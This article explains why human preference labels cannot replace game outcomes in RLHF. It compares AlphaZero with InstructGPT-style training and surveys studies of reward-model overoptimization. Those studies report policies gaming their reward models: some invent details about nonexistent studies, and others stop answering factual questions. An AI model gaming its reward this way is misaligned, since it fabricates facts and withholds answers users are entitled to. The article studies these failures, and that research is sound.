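# Why human preference labels cannot play the role of game outcomes in RLHF

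## What do a game result and a preference label each do in training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare a model's responses, a second neural network learns to predict which response they would choose, and the model then learns to produce responses that the second network scores highly. RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT in 2022, and the method became widely known when ChatGPT was released later that year.

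DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by reinforcement learning. It started with only the rules, played against itself, and reached a superhuman level in each game within 24 hours. RLHF uses much of the same vocabulary and some of the same methods, but its reward comes from a different source. A game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a computer can determine the result from the rules. No rule assigns a result to a summary or a letter of condolence, so RLHF asks people which outputs they prefer, trains a model to predict their answers, and uses those predictions as the reward.

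### AlphaZero's training loop

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do, such as which move to play or which response to write. AlphaZero's policy combines a neural network with a search procedure. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the network as a function that takes a board position s and returns a list p of probabilities, one for each move, and a single number v that estimates how the game will end. Researchers call the part that produces v the value network.

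Training begins with random parameters. Before each move the program runs 800 simulated continuations from the current position, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The simulations favor moves to which the network gives a high probability or a high value, and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The search then returns its own move probabilities, π, based on how often the simulations chose each move, and the program picks its move from these. It plays both sides in this way, which is why the method has the name self-play. When the game ends, the rules give it an outcome z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce a measure of error, then works on the following loss:

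(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual outcome. The second, a sum over the moves a, shrinks as the network's raw move probabilities approach those of the search, which gives the next search a better first guess. The third is a routine penalty on large parameters θ. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats, for about 44 million games in chess. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used a new network for self-play only after that network had beaten the best earlier one by a margin of 55 percent. AlphaZero has no such test and always plays with its latest parameters.

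The training run examined in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) drew its training positions from a store of the most recent million, and a newer network took over playing the games after every 1,000 training steps. The results that correct the network therefore come from games that almost the same network has just played.

The value of v that minimizes the average squared error is the average outcome from that position, so if draws are left out, a v of +0.9 corresponds to a 95 percent chance of winning. A single result z records exactly who won that game, but it is a noisy measure of any one position in it, because a player may reach a winning position on move 30 and blunder on move 60. Averaging over many games evens out this noise. The average also depends on the program's current strength, so the target shifts as its play improves.

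Even in chess, the engineers took some shortcuts in deciding results. In 80 percent of the self-play games that McGrath and colleagues describe, the program resigned once the value network gave it an expected score of 5 percent or less, which corresponds to a v of about −0.9. The network's own estimate therefore decided the result of those games. The other 20 percent were played to the end, so positions that the network had rated as lost still produced real results. Silver and colleagues also stopped very long games of chess and shogi and counted them as draws. These are small departures from the rules, and training still includes a steady supply of finished games that can expose wrong estimates.

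### The RLHF pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that produced InstructGPT. The researchers began with GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The labelers first wrote example answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which produced the starting policy.

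The researchers then sampled several responses to the same prompt and asked a labeler to rank them. A preference label is a person's statement of which of two responses to a prompt is better, so a single ranking provides many labels. The labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. On these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, a language model altered to return a single score r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y.

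To get from choices to scores, the fitting relies on an assumption that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that a labeler prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

The reward model gives a response a 50 percent chance of being preferred if the two scores are equal, 73 percent if it leads by one point, and 88 percent if it leads by two. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the labeler's actual choice. That loss is 0.13 if the model scored the chosen response two points above the other, and 2.13 if it scored it two points below. In the second case, gradient descent moves the two scores towards the labeler's order. At this stage, preference labels correct the reward model much as game results correct the value network.

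The Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve to turn differences in rating into chances of winning. Silver and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to AlphaZero's games to plot its progress, but the program never trained on them. RLHF does train on the fitted scores. These scores have no fixed zero, because adding ten points to every response leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a z of +1, which is a win in every game. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero, so they shifted the scores to make the labelers' own demonstrations average zero.

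In the last stage the policy receives a prompt, writes a response and collects the reward model's score, and the episode is over. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy in favor of responses that earned more than expected. The quantity it maximizes is the average of

r(x, y) − β log( P_new(y | x) / P_start(y | x) )

where P_new is the probability that the policy in training gives to the response and P_start the probability under the starting policy. The part after the minus sign is the KL penalty. Averaged over the responses that the new policy writes, the logarithm equals the KL divergence, a measure in nats (units of the natural logarithm) of how far the policy has moved from where it began. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, which is training past the point where a higher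 reward-model score still means a better response. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives a closely related reason: the penalty keeps the policy's output near the kind of text on which the reward model was fitted, where its scores deserve the most trust.

A little algebra shows how much protection this gives. For fixed scores, the policy that maximizes the expression above gives each response a probability proportional to

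P_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose the reward model overrates one response by half a point and β is 0.1. The best policy under this objective then gives that response e⁵, or about 148, times the odds it would have with a correct score. Raising β to 0.5 reduces the factor to 2.7. It also reduces the advantage of responses whose high scores are correct, because the penalty depends on distance from the starting policy, regardless of which scores are wrong.

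### The same mistake in both systems

Suppose one side in a chess position has an extra rook and an exposed king, and the value network gives that side +0.9. The attack on the king succeeds and that side loses, so the outcome z is −1. The error is 1.9, and the squared error is 3.61. If the estimate had been −0.9, the squared error would have been 0.01. Gradient descent lowers the estimate for this position and, because the network generalizes, for similar positions.

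The overestimate also leads to its own correction. Search favors moves that lead to highly valued positions, so a program that overrates an extra rook will keep entering positions where it has one, and each loss there produces another large prediction error. Underrated positions are harder to correct because the search tends to avoid them. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that some games reach positions it would otherwise have missed.

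Suppose a prompt asks why a software package will not install. Response A is fluent and confident but wrong, while response B is short and right. The reward model scores A two points above B, which means it predicts that 88 percent of labelers would choose A. During training the policy sometimes produces each response, and PPO makes A more likely. So far this resembles the chess case, because optimization has steered towards what the scorer overrates.

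No labeler reads A, and the reward model's parameters stay fixed during the run, so A receives the same high score the next time the policy writes it. No term in the objective depends on whether the advice works. The KL penalty reduces the reward for A only insofar as the starting policy seldom wrote such answers, and it would reduce the reward for an unusual correct answer in the same way.

The value network and the reward model are both neural networks fitted to limited data, and both make mistakes. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a deep network may introduce "spurious approximation errors" into the evaluation of chess positions. They argue that their search tolerates these errors because it averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel, while alpha-beta search carries the largest errors up to the move it chooses. Training a policy to maximize the reward model's score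 plausibly has a similar weakness, since overestimates are concentrated among the highest scores.

The two networks have different places in the training loop. The value network's output v is a forecast that is later checked against the game result z. The reward model's output r takes the place of z, and nothing later in an ordinary RLHF run checks it. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a value function for InstructGPT, initialized from the reward model, to predict the reward. Every batch corrected the value function's errors using the reward model's scores, but nothing corrected the errors in those scores.

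Fresh labels would check the reward model's scores. If the model scored A about two points above B but a labeler chose B, the loss of 2.13 would move the two scores towards the labeler's order. Ouyang and colleagues note that researchers can repeat the cycle indefinitely, collecting comparisons on the current best policy and fitting a new reward model. But most of their comparisons came from policies that had only been through the imitation stage, and the prompts for the reinforcement learning stage had no human labels.

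### AlphaGo with a reward model

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2024) imagined training AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, with RLHF. Labelers would look at two Go boards and say which they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, a reward model would learn to imitate their "vibe check", and AlphaGo would learn to play moves that led to boards with high scores. Karpathy thought this would have led nowhere interesting, for two reasons. People's impressions of a board can mislead, since the goal in Go is to win. Training would also soon lead AlphaGo to boards unlike any in the reward model's training data that received very high scores by accident. He considered the second problem much worse and reported that it also occurs in language models. After too much RLHF, a model may answer many prompts with "The the the the the the", which the reward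 model for some reason scores very highly.

Karpathy grants that researchers can label the freak boards that the reward model overrates and then refit the model, but adds that the next round of optimization will find others. Self-play makes this same repair millions of times, because every overrated position that AlphaZero enters produces a result that goes into the training data. If labels were as plentiful and quick as results, much of the second problem might go away, but the first would remain. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model would predict perfectly which boards people like, and a program trained on it would still be trained to reach those boards rather than to win.

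A program can learn chess well from comparisons based on game results, so the comparison format does not explain why preference labels cannot play the role of those results. DeepChess, one of the earlier chess programs that Silver and colleagues review, learned to compare pairs of positions from a database of human expert games and reached a strong grandmaster level. Its makers removed the drawn games, which makes sense if the winner of each game decided which position counted as better.

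Karpathy still considered RLHF useful because, for many tasks, picking the best of several candidates is easier than writing a good one. An ordinary labeler may struggle to write a poem about paperclips but still recognize the best of five. Training on labels can therefore make a policy better than what the labelers could have demonstrated. The InstructGPT results partly support him. Labelers preferred responses from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The test favored the method because training and evaluation both used labelers' preferences. But a separate group of labelers who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the gain went beyond the tastes of those who had.

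Karpathy also wrote in the same post that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, at production grade and at scale. That remark is now out of date. OpenAI released o1 a month later, and Willison (2025), a programmer who publishes a yearly review of language models, dates the turn towards verifiable rewards to that release. A verifiable reward is one that an automatic check computes, such as a unit test for a program or a known answer to a mathematics problem. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) described this training as a major new stage at the leading laboratories and the source of most of the year's progress in capability. It described RLHF as a comparatively thin and short stage, while training on verifiable rewards could run for much longer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the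 method, likewise treats RLHF as one part of a longer process, responsible mainly for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

Verifiable rewards are available for only some tasks. Karpathy's post listed four for which an objective reward was hard to imagine: summarizing an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about an installation problem, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. The code rewrite can be tested automatically by running both programs and comparing what they do, but a person or a model still has to judge a joke or a summary.

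Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call the usual reward for language models "prejudgement" because an expert approves or rejects an action before anyone has seen its consequences. A rater who reads a cake recipe prejudges it. A person who bakes the cake and reports how it tasted supplies a "grounded" reward, although the report is still a human opinion. Silver and Sutton hold that prejudgement usually sets an "impenetrable ceiling", because a policy cannot discover strategies whose merit the raters fail to see. They argue this from principle, without an experiment, and the fact that choosing an answer is easier than writing one suggests that the ceiling may lie well above the raters' own skill. Their distinction explains why a chess result is so useful, since it comes from the game itself, after the moves have had their consequences.

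Preference labels fall short of game results in five ways. They cost more, because a person must read and compare two responses for each label, while a computer can score a finished game for almost nothing. They also take longer to collect, and the policy may have changed by the time they can be used to correct it. Labels are noisy, and InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. A policy can also learn to manipulate labelers by writing what wins them over, whereas no chess move can change the definition of checkmate. Finally, there may be no ground truth behind the labels. AlphaZero tries to maximize the game result, z, itself, while a label records one person's opinion, and people may share no single true preference for it to measure.

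## What happens when the reward model is corrected rarely or never?

Ordinary RLHF gets its last true feedback before reinforcement learning begins, while self-play gets more after every game. Researchers have also tried options in between, such as collecting new labels after each round of training or checking a small share of the responses as the policy generates them.

To compare these options, researchers need a measure of quality that the policy does not train on. In the earliest experiments, the policy learned to play video games from preference labels, and the researchers withheld the real score from it. Later experiments with language models mostly replaced the labelers with a gold reward model, a stronger reward model whose scores count as the truth in the experiment.

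### Training against a frozen reward model

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games from people's comparisons of short video clips. They normally kept asking for comparisons while the program trained. In one variant they collected all the comparisons at the start, and the reward model then captured only part of the real goal. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so long rallies kept repeating the same pattern.

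Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested a frozen reward model more directly in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games using an expert's demonstrations and up to 6,800 preference labels, 500 at the start and the rest during training. In most runs, a program supplied the labels based on the real score. The researchers then froze the reward model from each game's best run and trained a new agent against it from scratch.

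From the first step, the new agent's reward model had been trained on all 6,800 labels, but the agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed steeply while the real score plummeted. The frozen model's labels described the behavior of an earlier agent. When the reward model kept learning, clips of any new trick soon reached the labeler, who could mark them down. Performance still dipped at times in those runs, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they froze the feedback.

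### A formula for overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. When they optimized policies against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

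They expressed the gain in gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. For this method the gain follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α reflects how much real improvement the reward model's scores produce at first, and β reflects how quickly the model's errors cancel that improvement. Gao and colleagues fitted separate values for each method.

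Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The gain rises from 0.75 at d = 1 to a peak of 1 at d = 2, then falls to 0.75 at d = 3 and zero at d = 4. The KL divergence in best-of-n is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so the gain peaks when n is roughly 150 and reaches zero when n is about 24 million. Beyond that point, the highest-scoring response is worse, on average, than a single random response from the starting policy. With the same values, the reinforcement learning formula would peak much later, at a d of about 20, or a KL divergence of about 400 nats.

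Larger reward models and more labels gave higher peak gold scores. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping earlier. Although the formula puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), it is hard to choose when to stop, because the reward model's own score is still rising there and only gold scores can show that the peak has passed.

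*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more labels at the start cannot fully solve the problem. A reward model generally cannot match human preferences everywhere, so fitting makes it as accurate as possible on its training responses, all written by the starting policy, at the expense of other responses. As training changes the policy, a different reward model would best fit the policy's current responses. Unlimited labels on the old responses would not produce that model, and training might still miss the best policy. Similarly, when a straight line is fitted to the first stretch of a curve, adding more points from that stretch does not make the line more accurate further along.

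Their remedy reuses the old labels. At intervals during training they refit the reward model and give each comparison between responses A and B the weight

[P_now(A) / P_start(A)] × [P_now(B) / P_start(B)]

If the current policy is ten times as likely as the starting policy to write response A and half as likely to write response B, the comparison between them gets a weight of five. This weighting fits the reward model mainly to the kind of response the policy now produces. It improved results on a summarization task and a chatbot task without any new labels.

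The remedy is limited because it can only reweight comparisons that labelers have already made. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. If the largest weight is ten times as big, the same guarantee therefore requires about a hundred times as many labels. After a policy has moved 100 nats, its typical responses are around e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as they were at the start, and no real dataset from the starting policy will contain anything like them.

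### A plateau instead of a collapse

A more recent experiment found a milder outcome. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from two model families, Qwen and Llama, against reward models from the same two families. The average of two larger reward models served as the gold reward. The researchers put all scores on a common scale and calculated how much of the policy's gain was unbacked:

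1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in reward-model score)

If the reward model's score rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, 40 percent of the gain in score is unbacked by the gold reward. After 600 training steps with no further feedback, the unbacked share was between 41 and 66 percent in the four combinations of policy and reward model. In one run, the share rose from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600. The gold reward in that run peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the later gain in the reward model's score was unbacked. Across the runs, the gold reward ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak.

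Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. An exploratory run with a looser penalty lost 0.067 standard deviations after its peak, while two runs with tighter penalties lost at most 0.007. This is weak evidence because each setting had only one run. The policies also moved far from their starting point despite the penalty, ending between 112 and 261 nats away.

The policies' behavior also changed a lot, even though the average stayed flat. None of the reward models could check facts. The Qwen model gave high scores to confident details, and the Llama model gave them to displays of diligence. Policies trained against the Qwen model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97 to 100 percent of test questions, up from 83 and 95 percent for the two starting policies. Policies trained against the Llama model learned to explain how a user might look something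 up. They left 67 and 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 percent before training.

Collecting more labels in advance did help. With best-of-64 sampling, the average unbacked share fell from 42 percent for reward models fitted to 5,000 comparisons to 17 percent for those fitted to 80,000. However, best-of-64 sampling moves a policy only about 3 nats, far less than the reinforcement learning runs did.

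### Correcting the reward model once

Developers who notice that a policy is exploiting its reward model can edit the model and continue training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, studied how far ahead they can predict the effect of an edit, using policies from the same set of experiments. They sample responses from the current policy and score them with the old and the new reward model. If the edit raises the scores of long responses more than those of short ones, they forecast that responses will grow longer. They use the same calculation, with unbacked reward in place of length, to forecast whether the edit will reduce or increase exploitation.

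Over the first 30 training steps, the forecasts ranked the edits by their effect on unbacked reward almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.94). By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits, which changed the value of features such as headers and lists, had reversed. Three real upgrades of the reward model kept their order. An edit that looks helpful on current responses can therefore turn out badly within a few hundred steps. In an analysis they label exploratory, the researchers linked the reversal to how much further the policy had moved.

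### Collecting new labels in rounds

Iterated RLHF repeats the cycle of labeling, fitting and training, each time with responses from the latest policy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared responses to 1,000 instructions, and a new reward model learned from those comparisons. The reward model had 70 million parameters in most runs.

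In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, much as the frozen-model experiments would suggest. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original policy kept a positive gold score at the same distance, and the reward model's scores had moved closer to the gold scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth, whichever design the researchers used.

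Pooling the labels from every round worked best, partly because the fourth reward model then had four times as many labels as the first. When the researchers instead trained each reward model on only the newest labels, the fourth had no more labels than the first, yet the fourth-round policy still avoided the collapse. The main difference was that the new labels covered responses from a policy that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. This comparison used four repetitions, while most of the others used eight.

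The policy's starting point mattered as well. In the most reliable method, the researchers discarded the trained policy after each round and restarted from the original. When they continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with an average gold score at or below zero in rounds three and four. Fixing the reward model did not undo what the policy had already learned from the faulty one. AlphaZero can keep training from its latest parameters without resets, probably because game results correct each mistake before much later learning depends on it.

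### When retraining reinforces errors

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining can also make matters worse. The policy writes the responses that labelers compare, so it influences what the next reward model will learn. A policy that took this influence into account would maximize

r(x, y) + s(x, y)

where r is the current score and s is what they call the parameter-steering term. It estimates how much the average score of the policy's responses would change if the reward model trained a little more on response y. To calculate it exactly, one works out how extra weight on y would shift the reward model's parameters, and then how that shift would change the average score.

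For a reward model that learns from direct quality ratings, they simplify the term to

s(x, y) ≈ −γ (r(x, y) − U(x, y)) ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

Here U is the response's true quality, γ sets the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly a training step on the response would change its score. The term lowers the value of overrated responses and raises that of underrated ones. Suppose response A has a score of 8 and a true quality of 5, response B has 7 for both, and γ‖∇r‖² is 0.5. A is then worth 8 − 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 6.5 and B is worth 7, so a policy that looked ahead would choose B.

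Ordinary RLHF leaves this term out and chooses A, because PPO treats the reward model as fixed while the policy trains. Retraining the reward model on new labels lowers A's score, but by then the policy may have moved on to other overrated responses. This repeats with each retraining. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure "alignment collapse".

It is especially likely when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality. In their simplest simulation, the policy chooses 50 numbers. True quality peaks at 10 when the first three numbers equal 2 and the others equal 0. The reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers, so it can only rise or fall steadily in any direction and never peaks. A penalty on large numbers stands in for the KL penalty.

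Arithmetic with their settings shows how accurate feedback can then push the policy away from the best choice. If we leave out the 47 irrelevant numbers and let the policy optimize fully against each version of the reward model, it settles on the ideal value of 2 only when each of the three weights is 0.4. With those weights, the reward model predicts a quality of 2.4, although the true quality is 10. Retraining corrects this underestimate by raising the weights, which pushes the policy past the peak. The process stops when each number is about 2.9, where predicted and true quality are both about 5, half the maximum. In the full simulation, the irrelevant numbers also drifted, while a policy with the correction term came close to the ideal.

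A second simulation used small neural networks as reward models. A network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples, led the policy away from the optimum. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated this collapse, as did training the small network on all samples so far. Enlarging the window to 500 samples did not reliably help.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy for 500 steps, with and without the correction term, and compared the answers on 817 questions about common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the policy with the term won 63 percent of comparisons. But calculating the term used the simulated labeler's feedback on all eight candidate responses at every step, while the standard method used its feedback on only one. This extra information could account for much of the gain. A version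 without this advantage won 54.6 percent of comparisons, a barely statistically significant difference. The simulated labeler was also unusual, since it rated a response by how predictable the text was to another language model. And the reward model could adjust only its final layer, and the theory predicts problems under this kind of restriction.

These findings fit those of Wolf and colleagues better than they first appear to. In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, the successful designs restarted the policy each time, and the best of them kept every label. Gauthier and colleagues let the policy continue and, in the runs that collapsed, gave a limited reward model only recent data. The policy also failed when Wolf and colleagues let it continue, and a larger reward model improved several of their weaker designs. Retraining seems to help when the reward model can learn from new labels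 without losing what it learned from old ones, and the policy restarts from a sound state. If a small reward model loses that earlier learning and the policy keeps its faults, training can fail even when every new label is accurate.

### Checking a few responses all the time

Self-play delivers corrections continuously, and Wang and colleagues tested a sparse version of this for RLHF. During training they picked a random share p of the policy's responses and checked each one against the gold reward. An unchecked response earned the reward model's score r as usual. A checked one earned

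g − F × max(0, r − g − τ)

where g is the gold reward, τ is a tolerance for ordinary disagreement between the two scores, and F sets the size of a fine. The researchers raised F as checks became rarer, so that p × F always equaled 1.

Suppose that a response has a score of 3 and a gold reward of 1, and that the tolerance is 0.8. The excess is 1.2. If the researchers check 20 percent of responses, F is 5 and the fine is 6. If they check 2 percent, F is 50 and the fine is 60. The expected fine is 1.2 either way. A little algebra gives the average reward of any response whose gap exceeds the tolerance:

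g + τ − p(r − g)

When p is small, this is almost the gold reward plus a constant. So even the 2 percent scheme removes, on average, any benefit from pushing the score further above the gold reward. In practice, though, the policy trains on long runs of unchecked responses, with an occasional very large penalty.

The researchers tested the scheme with a Qwen policy and a Qwen reward model. Because training now used the gold reward, they had two separate language models judge the results. The win rate below is the share of 300 prompts on which these judges preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. The number of gold scores is calculated from the 307,200 responses the policy wrote in each run.

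| Responses checked | Fine multiplier F | Gold scores used | Win rate | Unbacked share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0.666 | 41% |
| 2% | 50 | about 6,100 | 0.672 | 20% |
| 5% | no fine | about 15,400 | 0.680 | 37% |
| 5% | 20 | about 15,400 | 0.709 | 21% |
| 20% | 5 | about 61,400 | 0.714 | 11% |
| All | no fine | 307,200 | 0.757 | −26% |

The negative figure in the last row means the gold reward rose more than the reward model's score. Rare checks with heavy fines halved the unbacked share but barely improved the win rate. Checking 5 percent of responses closed nearly half the gap between no checks and full gold reward, and checking 20 percent added little more. Across the three schemes with fines, the win rate rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in checking, with a 95 percent interval of 1.6 to 6.5 points.

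Both the frequency of checks and the size of the penalties changed from one scheme to the next. Checking 5 percent of responses without a penalty raised the win rate by only 1.4 points, so most of the improvement came from the penalties. The researchers attributed part of the 2 percent scheme's weakness to noise. A few heavily penalized responses dominated each update, whereas milder penalties spread the correction over more responses. Game results do not have this problem, because they are frequent and always between -1 and 1.

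Two common repairs that used no true feedback did worse than leaving the reward model alone. A length penalty lowered the win rate to 0.604, and scoring each response by the lower of two reward models' scores lowered it to 0.614.

### Does a lightly trained policy need correction?

AlphaZero had to learn everything but the rules from the results of its games, whereas RLHF is usually a short round of training on a model that already writes well. One could therefore object that a lightly optimized policy never gets far enough from its training data to need anything like game results, and that developers can stop training before the reward model's errors matter.

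Some of the evidence supports this objection. In the run that Wang and colleagues followed closely, only 7 percent of the gain was unbacked at step 50. Best-of-n sampling with up to 256 candidates, which shifts the policy by at most 4.5 nats, never lowered the gold reward in their experiments. Even after 600 steps without correction, the judges preferred the trained policy to the starting one on two thirds of the prompts. The plateau in average quality supports more than the objection claims, because the gold reward did not collapse even though these policies were far from lightly optimized.

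But a plateau also means that further training with the uncorrected reward model had stopped improving the policy, even though a better policy was possible. The policy without checks ended with a gold reward of 1.67 standard deviations, while the policy trained on gold reward throughout reached 2.24 in the same number of steps. The judges, who had no part in the training, also preferred the policy trained on gold reward more often.

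Average reward also hid serious damage to particular abilities. The Llama policy's accuracy on the factual questions fell from 35 percent to 2 percent after training against the Llama reward model, because the policy had almost stopped answering them. Ending training early might have limited the damage, but the researchers kept only the final version of each policy, so nobody can tell when the policy stopped answering.

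Light optimization is a reasonable choice when the aim is a modest change in style or helpfulness. It works by giving up most of what reinforcement learning could add, and developers still need some true feedback to decide how much optimization is safe. It cannot keep a language model improving for as long as a chess program does.

### Limits of gold-model simulations

Unlike human labelers, a gold reward model scores a response in a fraction of a second and always gives the same response the same score. It is still a learned model with errors of its own, so it can score some responses higher than they deserve. Because its scores are consistent, inconsistent labels cannot explain the overoptimization in the simulations, and the same failures could occur even if human labelers never contradicted themselves.

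The remedies, however, may work less well with people than with a gold model. Ibarz and colleagues compared labels from human contractors with those from their simulated labeler on the same games. The human labels gave similar results in most games and better ones in Beamrider, but clearly worse ones in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this encouragement trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge they also penalized the character's death, although dying does not lower the game's score.

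Gold rewards are also estimates from a model. The two gold models that Wang and colleagues averaged agreed with each other on 91 percent of test pairs, and the independent judges agreed with their average on about 86 percent. If a gold model makes the same mistake as the reward model, the resulting gain is counted as real. The steering correction of Gauthier and colleagues also depends on accurate labels. Such labels discourage exploitation by lowering the scores of overrated responses, but if a response could sway the labelers, the correction might reward the policy for writing it.

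The random checks would also be hard to carry out with human labelers. Calculating a penalty requires the gap between the reward model's score and the true value on a common scale, and a person who picks the better of two responses doesn't provide that gap. At the 5 percent rate, people would also have to read and score about 15,400 responses in the seven to nine hours that the researchers' training run took.

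## How much more does a preference label cost than a game result?

AlphaZero played 44 million games in its nine-hour chess training run, or about 1,360 a second. Silver and colleagues trained its network on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions. Each of those 2.9 billion positions was labeled with the result of its game, so each result served as a training target about 65 times on average.

Human labels come in much smaller numbers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Collecting the 64,832 human comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". At three minutes each, they would take about 3,240 hours, which fits that description.

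The summaries were at most 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, but comparing them took three minutes because the labelers had several things to do. Before seeing the post, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean. They then compared the summaries with the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better.

| | AlphaZero in chess | Summarization at OpenAI |
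|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 44 million game results | 64,832 preference labels |
| Time to collect it | 9 hours | thousands of labeler hours |
| Examples used in reinforcement learning | 2.9 billion positions | 1 million summaries |
| Computing for reinforcement learning | 45,000 chip-hours to play, 576 to train | about 7,700 chip-hours |
| Starting point | random parameters | pretraining on 200–300 billion tokens, then imitation of human summaries |

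The chip-hours in the two columns are not comparable, because AlphaZero ran on two generations of Google's TPUs and the summarization models ran on GPUs. The chess figure comes from 5,000 chips that played the games and 64 that trained the network.

### The price of one judgement

At three minutes each, 44 million comparisons would take 2.2 million hours. That is about 1,100 working years of 2,000 hours, or more than 27 years for the 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, after four hours of training. Labeling as many comparisons as it played games in those four hours would take about a million hours.

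Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers by the hour. If an hour of labeling costs $20, a label that takes three minutes costs $1. AlphaZero needed about 3.7 seconds of chip time per game, so if an hour of chip time costs $1, a game costs about a tenth of a cent. On these assumptions, a label costs around a thousand times as much as a game result.

Even that ratio understates the difference. Nearly all of the chip time went into choosing moves, and checking whether the last one gave checkmate takes a computer almost no time. RLHF also needs computing to write the two responses before anyone can compare them. If we count only the cost of judging the game and the responses, the gap is far larger than a thousandfold.

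Commercial prices are harder to convert into a price per label. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. Each label would cost $1 if that contract covered 500,000 labels, or $10 if it covered 50,000. At those prices, 44 million labels would cost between $44 million and $440 million.

Buyers also pay for labels that they never use. Lambert expects them to discard more of the early batches, which arrive while the buyer and the supplier are still refining the instructions. When he worked at Hugging Face, the company's first purchase of human preference data didn't meaningfully improve its evaluation results. He thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never contribute to a final model. If a buyer discards a third of the labels, each remaining label costs 50% more.

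Ranking several responses at once, as InstructGPT's labelers did, lowers the price per comparison. A labeler who ranks nine responses reads nine texts and produces 36 comparisons, whereas 36 separate pairs would contain 72 texts. But many of those comparisons follow from the others, since a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of the 36 bits that 36 independent choices could contain.

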